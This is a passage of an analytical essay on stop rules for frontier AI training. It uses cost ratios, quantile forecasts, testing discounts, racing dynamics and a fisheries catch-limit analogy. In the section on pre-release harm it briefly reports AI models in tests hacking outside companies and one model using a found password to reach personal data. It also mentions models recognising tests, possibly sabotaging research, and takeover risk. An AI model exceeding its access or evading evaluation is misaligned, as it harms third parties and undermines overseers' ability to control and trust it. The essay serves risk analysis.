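where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds. They then multiply by a factor for the way the developer releases it. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and publishing the weights possibly as more, because anyone could then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

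The probability P can rise faster than one might expect, because a multi-stage attack on a company's network succeeds only if every stage does. If an attacker has an 80% chance at each of five stages, the attack works 33% of the time. With a model that raises each chance to 90%, it works 59% of the time, almost twice as often.

Estimates differ on the harm, h. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. The table below compares some invented cases with a $2 billion false alarm, valuing each life at $10 million. The last column uses the simple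 break-even formula, 1/(1+R).

| What crossing leads to | Expected harm | R | Halt if the chance of crossing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of damage, for certain | $1 billion | 0.5 | 67% |
| Cybercrime 1% higher for one year | $5 billion | 2.5 | 29% |
| A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people | $100 billion | 50 | 2% |
| A 10% chance of the same pandemic | $1 trillion | 500 | 0.2% |

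An event that only just meets the legal definition of a catastrophe would do less damage than the false alarm. The R of 99 used in earlier examples corresponds to an expected harm of about $200 billion. Even a small chance of a pandemic or an attack that disables a country's infrastructure would easily justify that much caution, but a slight increase in ordinary crime would hardly do so. R therefore depends mainly on the probabilities of rare disasters, which nobody has measured.

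### A later test can cut the ratio tenfold

The strongest reason to tolerate a larger forecast error is that the forecast is rarely the last safeguard. The developer will test the finished model before releasing it, and can withhold it if the test shows that it has crossed the threshold.

Suppose that R would be 990 without any later test, that all of the harm would come after release, and that the test catches 90% of crossings. Only one crossing in ten then leads to harm, so the expected cost of a missed threshold falls by a factor of ten and R becomes 99. The break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the developer may continue with runs that it would otherwise have had to halt. (A model caught by the test still has to wait for its safeguards, but the cost of that wait is small compared with these figures.)

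The discount applies only to harm that comes after the test. If R_before is the part of the ratio due to harm during training, testing or internal use, R_after is the part due to harm after release, and d is the share of crossings that the test catches, then

R = R_before + (1 − d) × R_after

With a total of 990 and a test that catches 90%, the results are as follows.

| Share of the harm that comes before the test | R with the test | Break-even probability |
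|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1% |
| 10% | 188 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 545 | 0.2% |
| All | 990 | 0.1% |

If a small share of the harm comes before the test, that sharply limits how far the test can lower R. When that share is a tenth, even a perfect test can't bring R below 99.

AI models have already caused harm before release, including during tests. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies and another in which a configuration mistake let Meta's Muse reach the internet and hack a company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into live outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, while working on an impossible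 task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and reached someone's personal data.

None of these incidents was nearly as bad as the disasters that make R large. They show one way that harm can occur early, but they don't show that it accounts for much of the expected harm. Theft may matter more, since a thief who copies the weights before the test can ignore its result. AI Futures Project judges in *How to pace the US frontier* that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's spies. The group also worries about models that do AI research inside the company, because a capable enough model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its aims.

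A developer can delay internal use of a model so that testing comes before some of this harm could occur. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the developer tests the model during the wait, the discount begins to apply to the dangers of internal research too, but not to theft.

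The 90% is also optimistic if the forecast and the test share a weakness. Poor elicitation, for example, both lowers the forecast and lets the finished model pass the test, so the test may miss the same crossings that the forecast missed. Anthropic warned investors that a model may recognise it is being tested, which the company called a "significant limitation", and that some abilities may become apparent only after deployment. A developer should therefore estimate the share of crossings its test would catch among runs whose forecasts were too low. If that share is 50%, an R of 990 falls only to 495.

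### When the developer pays for the delay but not the disaster

All of this assumes that whoever applies the rule counts everyone's losses. A developer that counts only its own will arrive at a very different ratio between the losses from a missed threshold and those from a false alarm.

Suppose R is 99 for society, and the developer bears the whole cost of a delay but only 1% of the harm from a missed threshold. Its private ratio is then 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and its break-even probability is 1/1.99, or about 50%. It will therefore use the median forecast, whereas society would want it to use the 99th percentile. Even with an excellent forecast and no errors in reasoning, the developer will accept about fifty times the risk that it should.

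Shareholders could bear more than 1% of the harm, but their maximum share falls as the disaster grows. *Anthropic posts USD 80.7B loss despite revenue surge ahead of IPO*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed its insurance. At the $2 trillion valuation the company hopes for, shareholders who lost everything would bear up to a fifth of the harm in a $10 trillion disaster, but at most 1% in a $200 trillion disaster. The private ratio is therefore least adequate for the largest harms, which are the ones that make R high.

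Delay can also cost a developer more than it costs society. When customers leave a halted developer for a competitor with a similar model, the developer loses their revenue but the customers lose little. If the delay costs the developer twice as much as it costs society, the private ratio in the example falls to about 0.5. The developer will then halt only when the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 67%, which is less cautious than halting when the median forecast crosses it.

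Liability law could narrow the gap by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep such liability but denies that it is enough to ensure safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him on this and agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". A court can't collect $200 trillion from a bankrupt company, and courts might not exist after the worst outcomes.

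Developers also have incentives to halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy those practices. To the extent this is true, halting earns the developer something and the private ratio rises. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

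Developers' fear for their own lives doesn't fully align their incentives with everyone else's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce the total risk, since such people could use the extra safety to go faster.

### If we stop, someone else will cross first

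The most common objection to halting is that it achieves nothing when competitors carry on. The rule can account for this by counting only the harm that a halt would prevent. Suppose R is 99 and there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon cross the same threshold without safeguards and do the same damage. A halt then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so the effective ratio falls to 9.9 and the break-even probability rises from 1% to about 9%.

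The objection is stronger if the rival developer is more careless or hostile. A halt that gives such a rival the lead may increase the total harm, so it could be a mistake even if the forecast of a crossing was correct. Amodei calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

Developers consider what other developers do in their own safety policies. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the risk its model adds to what others have already created.

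The trouble with this argument is that every developer can use it. If each of five companies expects the other four to continue, each has a reason to continue, and so they all do, even though all five might prefer that everyone halt. Coordination could prevent this. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that outsiders can check, so that a careful company doesn't have to match the thresholds of the least careful one. If the rule binds every company, the 90% in the example drops towards zero and R returns to 99.

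International coordination is harder. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by four to eight months. But Chinese companies rely heavily on imitating American models and on American discoveries, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. On these estimates, the United States can use some of its lead for safety work and speed up again if a rival comes close. A six-week halt would use between a sixth and a third of the current lead if China's progress were entirely independent, and less if slowing American progress also slows China's. Racing ahead can even shrink the lead if security is poor, because thieves would have better models to steal.

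This reply works better for a country than for a company. American developers are so close in capability that a company that halts alone for three months may lose its entire lead. According to TechTrenches, Amodei has estimated that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Whether a halt is worth losing some of the lead depends on what people do with the time. AI Futures Project supposes, purely as an illustration, that rushing to the most capable systems carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that rules requiring companies to keep their risk low could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. There is room for more safety work. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, 6% of its AI research and development computing went to safety. Moving another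 10% of that computing to safety during a halt would more than double safety's share. If everyone just waited, the risk would be the same after the halt as before it, and rivals would be closer.

Lifland's estimate of two or three days weakens the arguments both for and against short, unilateral halts. Anthropic's postponement is very unlikely to have given China a decisive advantage or the world much time to prepare, though it did give Anthropic six weeks to protect one model from theft. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore prefers to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

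## From the cost ratio to an upper quantile

Comparing the expected costs of halting and continuing gives a break-even probability of 1/(1 + R), which determines the quantile of the forecast that a developer should compare with the threshold.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that the finished model would cross the threshold. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed threshold, so that R = C_M/C_F. In the simplest case a correct decision costs nothing. Halting then costs C_F if the model would have stayed below the threshold, and continuing costs C_M if the model crosses it:

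expected cost of halting = C_F(1 − p)

expected cost of continuing = C_M·p

The developer should halt when C_M·p is greater than C_F(1 − p). Dividing both sides by C_F gives R·p > 1 − p, and therefore

p > 1/(1 + R) = p*

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A developer that can't put a dollar figure on either mistake can still use the rule if it can decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed threshold.

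In reality a correct halt also involves a delay. If that delay costs S, halting has an expected cost of C_F(1 − p) + S·p, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = C_F/(C_F + C_M − S)

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the same formula for a client who can pay to reduce a loss but not eliminate it.

If the delay costs the same whether or not the model would have crossed the threshold, S equals C_F and the formula reduces to p* = 1/R. The change is small at an R of 99, where p* rises from 1% to 1.01%, but large at low ratios. If a false alarm costs $2 billion and a missed threshold costs $5 billion, p* rises from 29% to 40%. If the missed threshold costs only $1 billion, the developer should not halt even when it is certain that the model will cross, because it would pay $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of damage. Under the simple formula, it would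 halt at 67%. A developer can avoid this mistake and keep the simple formula by subtracting S from C_M before calculating R.

Meteorologists call the version with S equal to C_F the cost-loss model. Someone who can pay C for protection against a storm, and would otherwise lose L if it comes, should pay whenever the probability of the storm exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather forecasting system, traces the model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

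### The same rule as a quantile

Let F(x) be the probability that the finished model's capability is at most x. The probability of crossing is then 1 − F(T), and the developer should halt when

1 − F(T) > 1/(1 + R), which is the same as F(T) < R/(1 + R)

If less than R/(1 + R) of the distribution lies below the threshold T, then the R/(1 + R) quantile lies above T. So a developer that halts when this quantile exceeds T makes the same decisions as one that halts when the probability of crossing T exceeds 1/(1 + R).

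| R | Halt if the chance of crossing exceeds | Quantile to compare with T | Margin if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 90th percentile | 1.28 standard deviations |
| 99 | 1% | 99th percentile | 2.33 standard deviations |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9th percentile | 3.09 standard deviations |

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) illustrates the equivalence with rain. Someone who should take precautions at a 10% chance of rain can instead take them whenever the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero.

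The quantile is often easier to work with because it is in the same units as the forecast and the threshold. The developer can read off the margin, which is how far the central forecast must be from T for training to continue. The equivalence holds for a distribution of any shape, but the multiples in the last column apply only to a bell curve.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's median forecast for a run is 50 points on an open-ended capability scale, and the threshold is 70. Its forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 8 points, and R is 99.

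The threshold is 20 points above the median, or 2.5 standard deviations, so the chance of crossing it is 0.62%. This is below 1%, so the developer should continue. The quantile gives the same answer, since the 99th percentile is 50 + 2.33 × 8 = 68.6, just below the threshold of 70. If a false alarm costs $2 billion and a missed threshold costs $198 billion, the expected cost is about $1.2 billion for continuing and about $2 billion for halting.

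The threshold may also be uncertain. If the developer's best guess is still 70, but with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 6 points, the total standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, because the variances of independent errors add. The threshold is now two standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is 2.3%. The expected cost of continuing rises to $4.5 billion while that of halting barely changes, so the developer should halt. The required margin has grown from 18.6 points to 23.3, which is more than the 20-point gap.

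Assuming independence may understate the risk. Testers who underrate what a model can do might also overrate how much ability an attacker needs, so the model would be stronger than forecast when the true threshold is lower than estimated. If the two errors always went together in this way, their spreads would add up to 14 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold would be almost 8%.

### How precise the forecast has to be

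The same arithmetic gives the accuracy a forecast needs to justify continuing. With a gap of 20 points and normal errors, the total spread, measured as a standard deviation, can be at most 20/2.33 = 8.6 points for an R of 99, and 20/3.09 = 6.5 points for an R of 999. Researchers more often publish the average size of their errors than the standard deviation. For normal errors centred on zero, the average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so these limits correspond to average errors of 6.9 and 5.2 points.

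If missing a threshold is ten times as harmful, the requirement tightens by only a quarter. This is peculiar to the bell curve, whose tail thins so fast that a little extra distance greatly reduces the chance of a miss.

However, the limit applies to the total spread, which includes uncertainty about the threshold T. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 6 points, the capability forecast itself can have a standard deviation of at most 6.2 points for an R of 99, and only 2.4 for an R of 999. At an R of 9,999, the total can't exceed 5.4 points, so the developer would have to halt even with a perfect capability forecast. It would then gain more from studying what attackers can do with a given level of ability than from fitting better curves to its training runs.

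A developer that can't reach the required precision can also widen the gap between its median forecast and the threshold. With a total spread of 10 points and an R of 99, it may continue if the median forecast is no higher than 46.7. Planning a somewhat smaller run might bring the forecast down to that level, and the developer would lose much less than by giving up the run.

### When the damage grows with the overshoot

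So far we have assumed that missing the threshold does the same harm whether the model passes T by one point or by thirty. This is reasonable if the danger comes from one particular ability that a model either has or lacks, but not if every further gain in ability lets an attacker do more harm.

Suppose instead that each point above T adds the same amount, k, to the damage. The expected damage from continuing is then k times the expected overshoot, where a model that stays below T has an overshoot of zero. In the worked example, adding uncertainty about T makes a crossing 3.7 times as likely and raises the average overshoot among crossings from 2.6 points to 3.7, so the expected damage becomes 5.3 times as large. A single quantile is no longer enough to decide whether to halt, because two forecasts can have the same 99th percentile but very different expected damage beyond it.

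Economists and statisticians have studied a related problem, in which someone must choose a number and incurs a loss for missing in either direction. A developer faces this problem when deciding how capable a model its safeguards should be able to handle. Suppose each point by which the safeguards fall short costs R times as much as each point of unnecessary strength. This loss function is called pinball loss, and its graph is two straight lines of unequal slope that meet at zero error.

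Raising the planned level by one small step saves R if the model turns out more capable than that level, and wastes 1 if it turns out less capable. The step is worth taking as long as R(1 − F) is greater than F, where F is the probability that capability falls below the planned level. The best level is therefore where F equals R/(1 + R), the same quantile as in the stop rule. With an R of 99 and the original spread of 8 points, the developer should build safeguards for a model at 68.6, even though it expects one at 50.

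Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that minimising pinball loss over a set of data yields the sample quantile, and extended the idea to quantiles that depend on other variables, such as compute. Clive Granger had used the same loss function for forecasting in 1969. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, calculated how much ignoring the asymmetry raises expected loss. By their formulas, a developer with normally distributed forecast errors and an R of 99 that prepares for the median has about 15 times the expected loss of one that prepares for the 99th percentile.

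Damage may also accelerate. The LINEX loss function, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in the 1970s and Arnold Zellner took up in 1986, is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

L(e) = b[exp(a·e) − a·e − 1]

Here e is the actual capability minus the level the developer prepared for, b sets the scale, and a, if positive, sets how fast the harm from a shortfall accelerates. For normal errors with standard deviation s, the best level is the mean plus (a/2)·s². The margin therefore grows with the square of the spread, whereas under pinball loss it grows in proportion to it. The table compares pinball loss at an R of 99 with a LINEX function chosen to give the same margin at a spread of 8. (Its a is 0.58, which means that the harm from a large shortfall doubles about every 1.2 points.)

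| Standard deviation | Margin under pinball loss | Margin under LINEX loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 23 | 29 |
| 16 | 37 | 74 |

If the harm accelerates like this, a developer with a vague forecast needs an enormous margin. If the forecast's upper tail is heavy enough, the expected LINEX loss is infinite at every level. No real disaster does infinite damage, so the developer then has to decide where the harm levels off.

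Granger had shown that a forecaster with normal errors should add a constant to the mean. Christoffersen and Diebold conclude that, under both loss functions, this constant is right only while the uncertainty stays the same. A developer that always requires a margin of 18.6 points is right at a spread of 8 and an R of 99. At a spread of 10 it would accept a 3.1% chance of crossing, and at a spread of 4 it would halt runs with only a two-in-a-million chance of crossing. Christoffersen and Diebold also point out that when uncertainty is very low, adding nothing can beat adding a fixed margin that suits average conditions.

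### Applying caution only once

A developer needs a probability distribution for the outcome and a statement of the loss from each mistake. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) treats these as separate ingredients of a decision. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated from both. Inside a company, forecasters should supply the distribution and managers should specify the losses.

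Single-number forecasts cause trouble because the forecaster has to choose which summary of the distribution to report. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) observes that the right choice is rarely clear unless someone has specified the loss or named the summary. A conscientious forecaster who knows that underestimates are dangerous may well round up.

Suppose the forecasters in the worked example, before anyone raises doubts about T, report 55 instead of 50 to be on the safe side. The managers take 55 for the median, add 18.6 points, get 73.6 and halt, although the true 99th percentile is 68.6 and they should have continued. Raising the forecast by less than two points would have reversed the decision. If the forecasters report the 99th percentile instead of the median, the managers will arrive at 87.2, a level the model has less than two chances in a million of exceeding. Nobody in the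 company chose the R of about 600,000 that would justify this much caution.

A developer can also count its caution twice by setting the threshold early. Suppose it thinks the danger begins at 80 but sets T at 70 for safety, and its total spread is 10 points. The chance of passing 70 is 2.3%, so at an R of 99 it should apparently halt, yet the chance of passing 80 is only 0.13%. An early threshold can be useful, for example to give security staff time to react, but crossing it does less harm on average, so the developer should lower R to match.

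An unshaded distribution is also useful for more than one decision. *GenCast* makes this point about weather forecasts, which serve both people who act on a small chance of a storm and people who wait until they are fairly sure. Suppose tighter access controls would prevent the same harm as a halt at a tenth of the cost. The ratio for that decision is about 990 instead of 99, so the break-even probability is 0.1% instead of 1%. With a 0.62% chance of crossing, the developer should tighten the controls and continue the run. The developer couldn't work this out from a single number already shaded for the decision to halt.

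Also, if forecasters shade their estimates by adding a private margin, nobody can later tell how large their real errors were or which way they leaned.

Forecasters who distrust their managers will still be tempted to add a hidden margin to their forecasts, and their distrust may sometimes be justified. The margin works only until the managers notice it and start subtracting it, so forecasters would do better to report the median along with the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, state that these contain no added margin, and argue openly for a higher R.

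### Catch limits in American fisheries

Fisheries managers on the US west coast have used a quantile rule with this division of labour since 2011. Their scientists estimate an overfishing limit for each stock, the largest annual catch consistent with the highest sustainable long-run yield. The estimate may be too high, so managers set the permitted catch below it. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends the rules, chooses P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. Its scientific committee chooses σ, the uncertainty of the estimate.

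The rule treats the true limit as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve and the true figure is as likely to be half the estimate as double it. The permitted catch is

catch = estimated limit × exp(z·σ)

where z is the number of standard deviations that marks off a share P* of the bell curve, and is negative when P* is below one half. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, give an example. With σ at 0.36 and P* at 0.40, z is −0.25 and the catch is 91% of the estimated limit. The danger here is a true limit lower than the estimate, so the managers use a quantile below the median, where an AI developer would use one above it.

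Ralston and colleagues obtained the 0.36 by comparing repeated assessments of the same 17 stocks. For Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied, estimates of the 1985 spawning stock from 15 assessments ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Across all stocks, the typical disagreement between assessments was 37%, about twice the 18% error reported in the assessments themselves. The shortspine thornyhead had one of the smallest reported errors, 9%, but the largest disagreement between assessments. The researchers considered 0.36 a lower bound because it left out errors in projecting the stocks forward and in estimating the best rate of fishing.

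If σ is set too low, the rule fails without anyone noticing. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council, which uses a similar method, warns that the chance of overfishing will then be higher than the managers intended. In 2019, the standard reduction for a well-studied Pacific stock was still 4.4%, according to *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019). Since the 2021–22 fishing seasons, the Pacific scientists have used larger values of σ, which also increase as an assessment ages.

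The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) still caps P* at 0.45. The Council applied that value to canary rockfish, for which the estimated limit for 2027 is 694 tonnes and the permitted catch is 643 tonnes, or 7% lower. That implies a σ of about 0.6. For English sole, the limit is 4,072 tonnes and the permitted catch is 3,168 tonnes, or 22% lower, which matches a σ of 2. The scientists chose the same σ for Pacific sardine in 2026–27 (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026).

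These are mild precautions. If P* is the break-even probability, 0.45 corresponds to an R of only about 1.2, which treats a tonne caught above the true limit as about 1.2 times as bad as a tonne left in the sea unnecessarily. The Council doesn't derive P* from costs in this way, but the comparison shows that the implied ratio is far below those that a possible catastrophe would justify. The table gives the permitted catch as a share of the estimated limit.

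| σ | P* = 0.45 (R = 1.2) | P* = 0.40 (R = 1.5) | P* = 0.01 (R = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 96% | 91% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 86% | 25% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% | 1% |

Poor knowledge of a stock does little harm when R is close to 1, but the harm grows as R rises. At an R of 99, managers would have to close the fishery for any stock they knew as little about as English sole.

Separating the scientists' σ from the Council's P* doesn't protect either from pressure. Permitted catches of several important stocks fell after 2021, partly because of the larger σ. In a joint report, staff of the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) examined the option of raising the cap on P* to 0.499, which would remove almost all of the reduction for uncertainty. They noted that the scientific committee would first have to confirm that a higher cap didn't require a different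 σ. Federal guidelines would allow the change, since they suggest only that the permitted catch should have at least a 50% chance of not causing overfishing (Pacific Fishery Management Council, *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines*, 2019).

The Pacific Fishery Management Council can also depart from its usual formula for a single stock. In June 2026 it set the 2027–28 catch of widow rockfish at 6,238 tonnes, under a rule that subtracts one tonne from the overfishing limit. Its *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* lists this rule as "OFL – 1".

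## How much margin skewed and heavy-tailed errors demand

The margin of 2.33 standard deviations at an R of 99 is correct only if forecast errors are normally distributed. Skew and heavy tails both increase it. The simplest kind of skew increases the margin by roughly the same percentage at any R, while a heavy tail also makes it grow much faster as R rises.

### A lopsided forecast

A two-piece normal distribution can represent a skewed forecast by joining the left half of a narrow bell curve to the right half of a wide one. The Bank of England and Sweden's central bank began using it in the late 1990s to publish inflation forecasts in which the risks on one side looked greater. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces the distribution to a posthumous 1897 book by the German scientist Gustav Fechner.

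Take the earlier run, with a forecast of 50, a threshold of 70 and an R of 99, but let the spread be 5 points below the peak and 11 above it. The overall standard deviation is 8.3 points, close to the original 8. By the formula Wallis gives, a share σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) of the probability lies below the peak, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the lower and upper spreads. That is 31%, which leaves 69% above. The chance of passing the threshold is

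P = [2σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂)] × [1 − Φ((70 − 50)/σ₂)] = 1.375 × 0.0345 = 4.7%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the symmetric forecast the chance was 0.62%, so the developer could continue. Now it should halt.

The forecast of 50 is the mode, or most likely value, of the skewed distribution. The distribution's mode, median and mean differ, so each needs a different margin. In a bell curve all three coincide, so forecasters don't have to say which one they are reporting.

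| Point forecast | Value | Distance to the 99th percentile (76.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 50 | 26.9 |
| Median | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Mean | 54.8 | 22.1 |

If the managers are told 50 and add the bell curve's margin of 18.6 points, they get 68.6 and continue. If they are told 53.8 and add the same margin, they get 72.4 and halt. The second decision is right, but only because the threshold is 70. If it were 75, they would continue despite a 1.6% chance of crossing it, which is too high.

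Most of the extra danger in this example comes from the distribution's higher center, not its long upper tail. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would still put 3.3% of its probability above 70. A developer that reports the mean or median instead of the mode has therefore dealt with much of the problem.

The margin above the mode is about 1.4 times the original bell curve's whether R is 99, 999 or 9,999, because each half of the distribution still thins out the way a bell curve does. There is no particular reason for forecast errors to have this shape. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who reinvented the curve soon after Fechner's book appeared, wrote that its "essential attribute" was its "deficiency of *a priori* justification".

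### The same middle with a heavier tail

The heavy-tailed forecast in the first comparison of shapes was a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). Scaled to the running example, it puts half of the results between 44.6 and 55.4, as the bell curve does, so a developer that looked only at its ordinary errors could hardly tell the two apart.

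The chance of passing 70, however, rises from 0.62% to 3.3%, and the decision flips again. If a missed threshold costs $198 billion and a false alarm $2 billion, as before, the expected cost is now $6.5 billion for continuing and $1.9 billion for halting. The relative difference between the two distributions is greater for larger errors. An error of more than 30 points has a 1.2% chance under the t distribution and a less than 0.01% chance under the bell curve.

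The table gives the required margins in standard deviations of the bell curve, each worth 8 points here.

| R | Quantile | Bell curve | Matched t | Matched t, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.44 | 11.6 |
| 99 | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 4.00 | 32.0 |
| 999 | 99.9th percentile | 3.09 | 9.01 | 72.1 |

When R is 9, the shape of the tail hardly changes the margin. When R is 99, it nearly doubles the margin, and the developer could continue only if its median forecast were 38 or lower. When R is 999, it nearly triples the margin.

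The comparison depends on which property the two curves share. This t distribution has a standard deviation of 12.2 points, and a bell curve with the same standard deviation would put 5.1% above 70, more than the t distribution does. A developer that knows the true standard deviation but wrongly assumes normal errors would therefore be too cautious at this threshold. Its margin would be slightly too small at the 99th percentile (28.4 points instead of 32.0) and much too small at the 99.9th (37.8 points instead of 72.1).

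### How the margin grows with the cost ratio

These differences follow from how fast each tail thins. The required margin m is the distance at which the chance of a larger error equals 1/(1 + R). Solving for m gives a different growth law for each kind of tail. (Here b and σ are scales in points, and α is the exponent of the power law.)

| Tail | Chance of an error above m | Required margin | Increase when R goes from 99 to 999 |
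|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | falls roughly as exp(−m²/2σ²) | roughly σ√(2 ln R) | 33% |
| Exponential | exp(−m/b) | b·ln(1 + R) | 50% |
| Power law | (b/m)^α | b·(1 + R)^(1/α), or about R^(1/α) | 115% if α is 3 |

The normal formula is only a guide to how the margin grows with R, not to its exact size. At R = 99 it gives 3.03 standard deviations, but the exact margin is 2.33. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with α = 3, so its margin eventually grows as the cube root of R, though it grows slightly faster than that between R = 99 and R = 999.

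A developer can rarely estimate R to better than a factor of ten, because the probabilities of rare disasters are so uncertain. This does little harm with normal errors, where a tenfold increase in R tightened the required precision by only a quarter. With the matched t distribution, the same increase cuts the largest spread that would let the run continue by more than half, from 5.0 points to 2.2. (Each figure is the standard deviation of the normal distribution with the same interquartile range as the t distribution.) For a power law with an α of 1, the margin is proportional to R, so a tenfold error in R produces a tenfold error in the margin.

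### A margin for any shape

A developer that doesn't know the shape of its error distribution can still guarantee a margin if it knows the mean and standard deviation. The guarantee comes from Cantelli's inequality, named after the Italian mathematician Francesco Cantelli. Let e be a forecast error with mean zero and standard deviation s. For any positive m and u, if e is at least m, then (e + u)² is at least (m + u)². The chance of that can't be greater than the average of (e + u)² divided by (m + u)², so

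P(e ≥ m) ≤ (s² + u²)/(m + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest when u equals s²/m, which gives

P(e ≥ m) ≤ s²/(s² + m²)

Setting this equal to the break-even probability, 1/(1 + R), gives m = s√R. At an R of 99, the guaranteed margin is 9.95 standard deviations, more than four times the margin for a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 8, that is 80 points. The developer would need a standard deviation of 2 to continue with a gap of 20 points.

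This margin is usually far too cautious, because only a very strange distribution needs all of it. In the running example, 99 runs out of 100 would have to finish 0.8 points below the forecast and the hundredth 80 points above it. If the developer assumes that the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality cuts the margin to 6.6 standard deviations. Even the heavy-tailed t distribution needs only 32 points at an R of 99, while Cantelli's inequality, applied to that distribution's standard deviation of 12.2, gives a margin of 122.

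Cantelli's margin is appropriate when a rare, extreme result is a real possibility, for instance if the run uses a new training method that will probably add nothing but might transform the model. It is also useful as a check, because if the threshold is more than s√R above the mean forecast, the shape of the tail doesn't affect the decision.

The guarantee fails when the standard deviation isn't finite. For a power-law tail, the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the standard deviation is infinite if α is 2 or less. A forecaster can still calculate the standard deviation of past errors, but it never settles, because rare huge errors keep pushing it up. A quantile is still finite in these cases. For example, a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has an infinite standard deviation, but when it is scaled to have the same middle half as before, its 99th percentile is 46 points above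 the median. Estimating such a quantile from a short record is a separate problem.

### When the harm has a limit and when it doesn't

The claim that heavy tails make every margin too small is true only if the harm can grow without limit. It is easy to confuse with the claim that heavy tails require a larger margin.

If missing a threshold always does the same harm, every error distribution has a sufficient margin, however heavy its tail. The chance of crossing the threshold falls towards zero as the margin grows, so at some margin it drops below 1/(1 + R). The same holds if the harm grows with the overshoot but has a maximum. The developer can then calculate R from the maximum harm, and the margin for that R is enough.

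The tail matters more when harm grows with the size of the overshoot, even if the expected harm is finite. In the running example, a crossing is about 5 times as likely under the t distribution as under the bell curve, and the average overshoot among crossings is 12 points instead of 2.6. If each extra point adds the same damage, the expected damage is 25 times as large.

When the threshold is 40 points above the median instead of 20, the average overshoot when errors cross it shrinks to 1.5 points under the bell curve but grows to 21 under the t distribution. Disasters therefore have no typical size under a heavy tail, which is why *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) objects to treating a disaster as a yes-or-no event.

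If the overshoot has a power-law tail with exponent α, and the damage grows as the overshoot raised to the power β, the expected harm is finite only if α is greater than β. When α is 3, for example, the expected harm is finite if damage grows with the square of the overshoot but infinite if it grows with the cube. If damage grows exponentially with the overshoot, the expected harm is infinite for any power-law tail.

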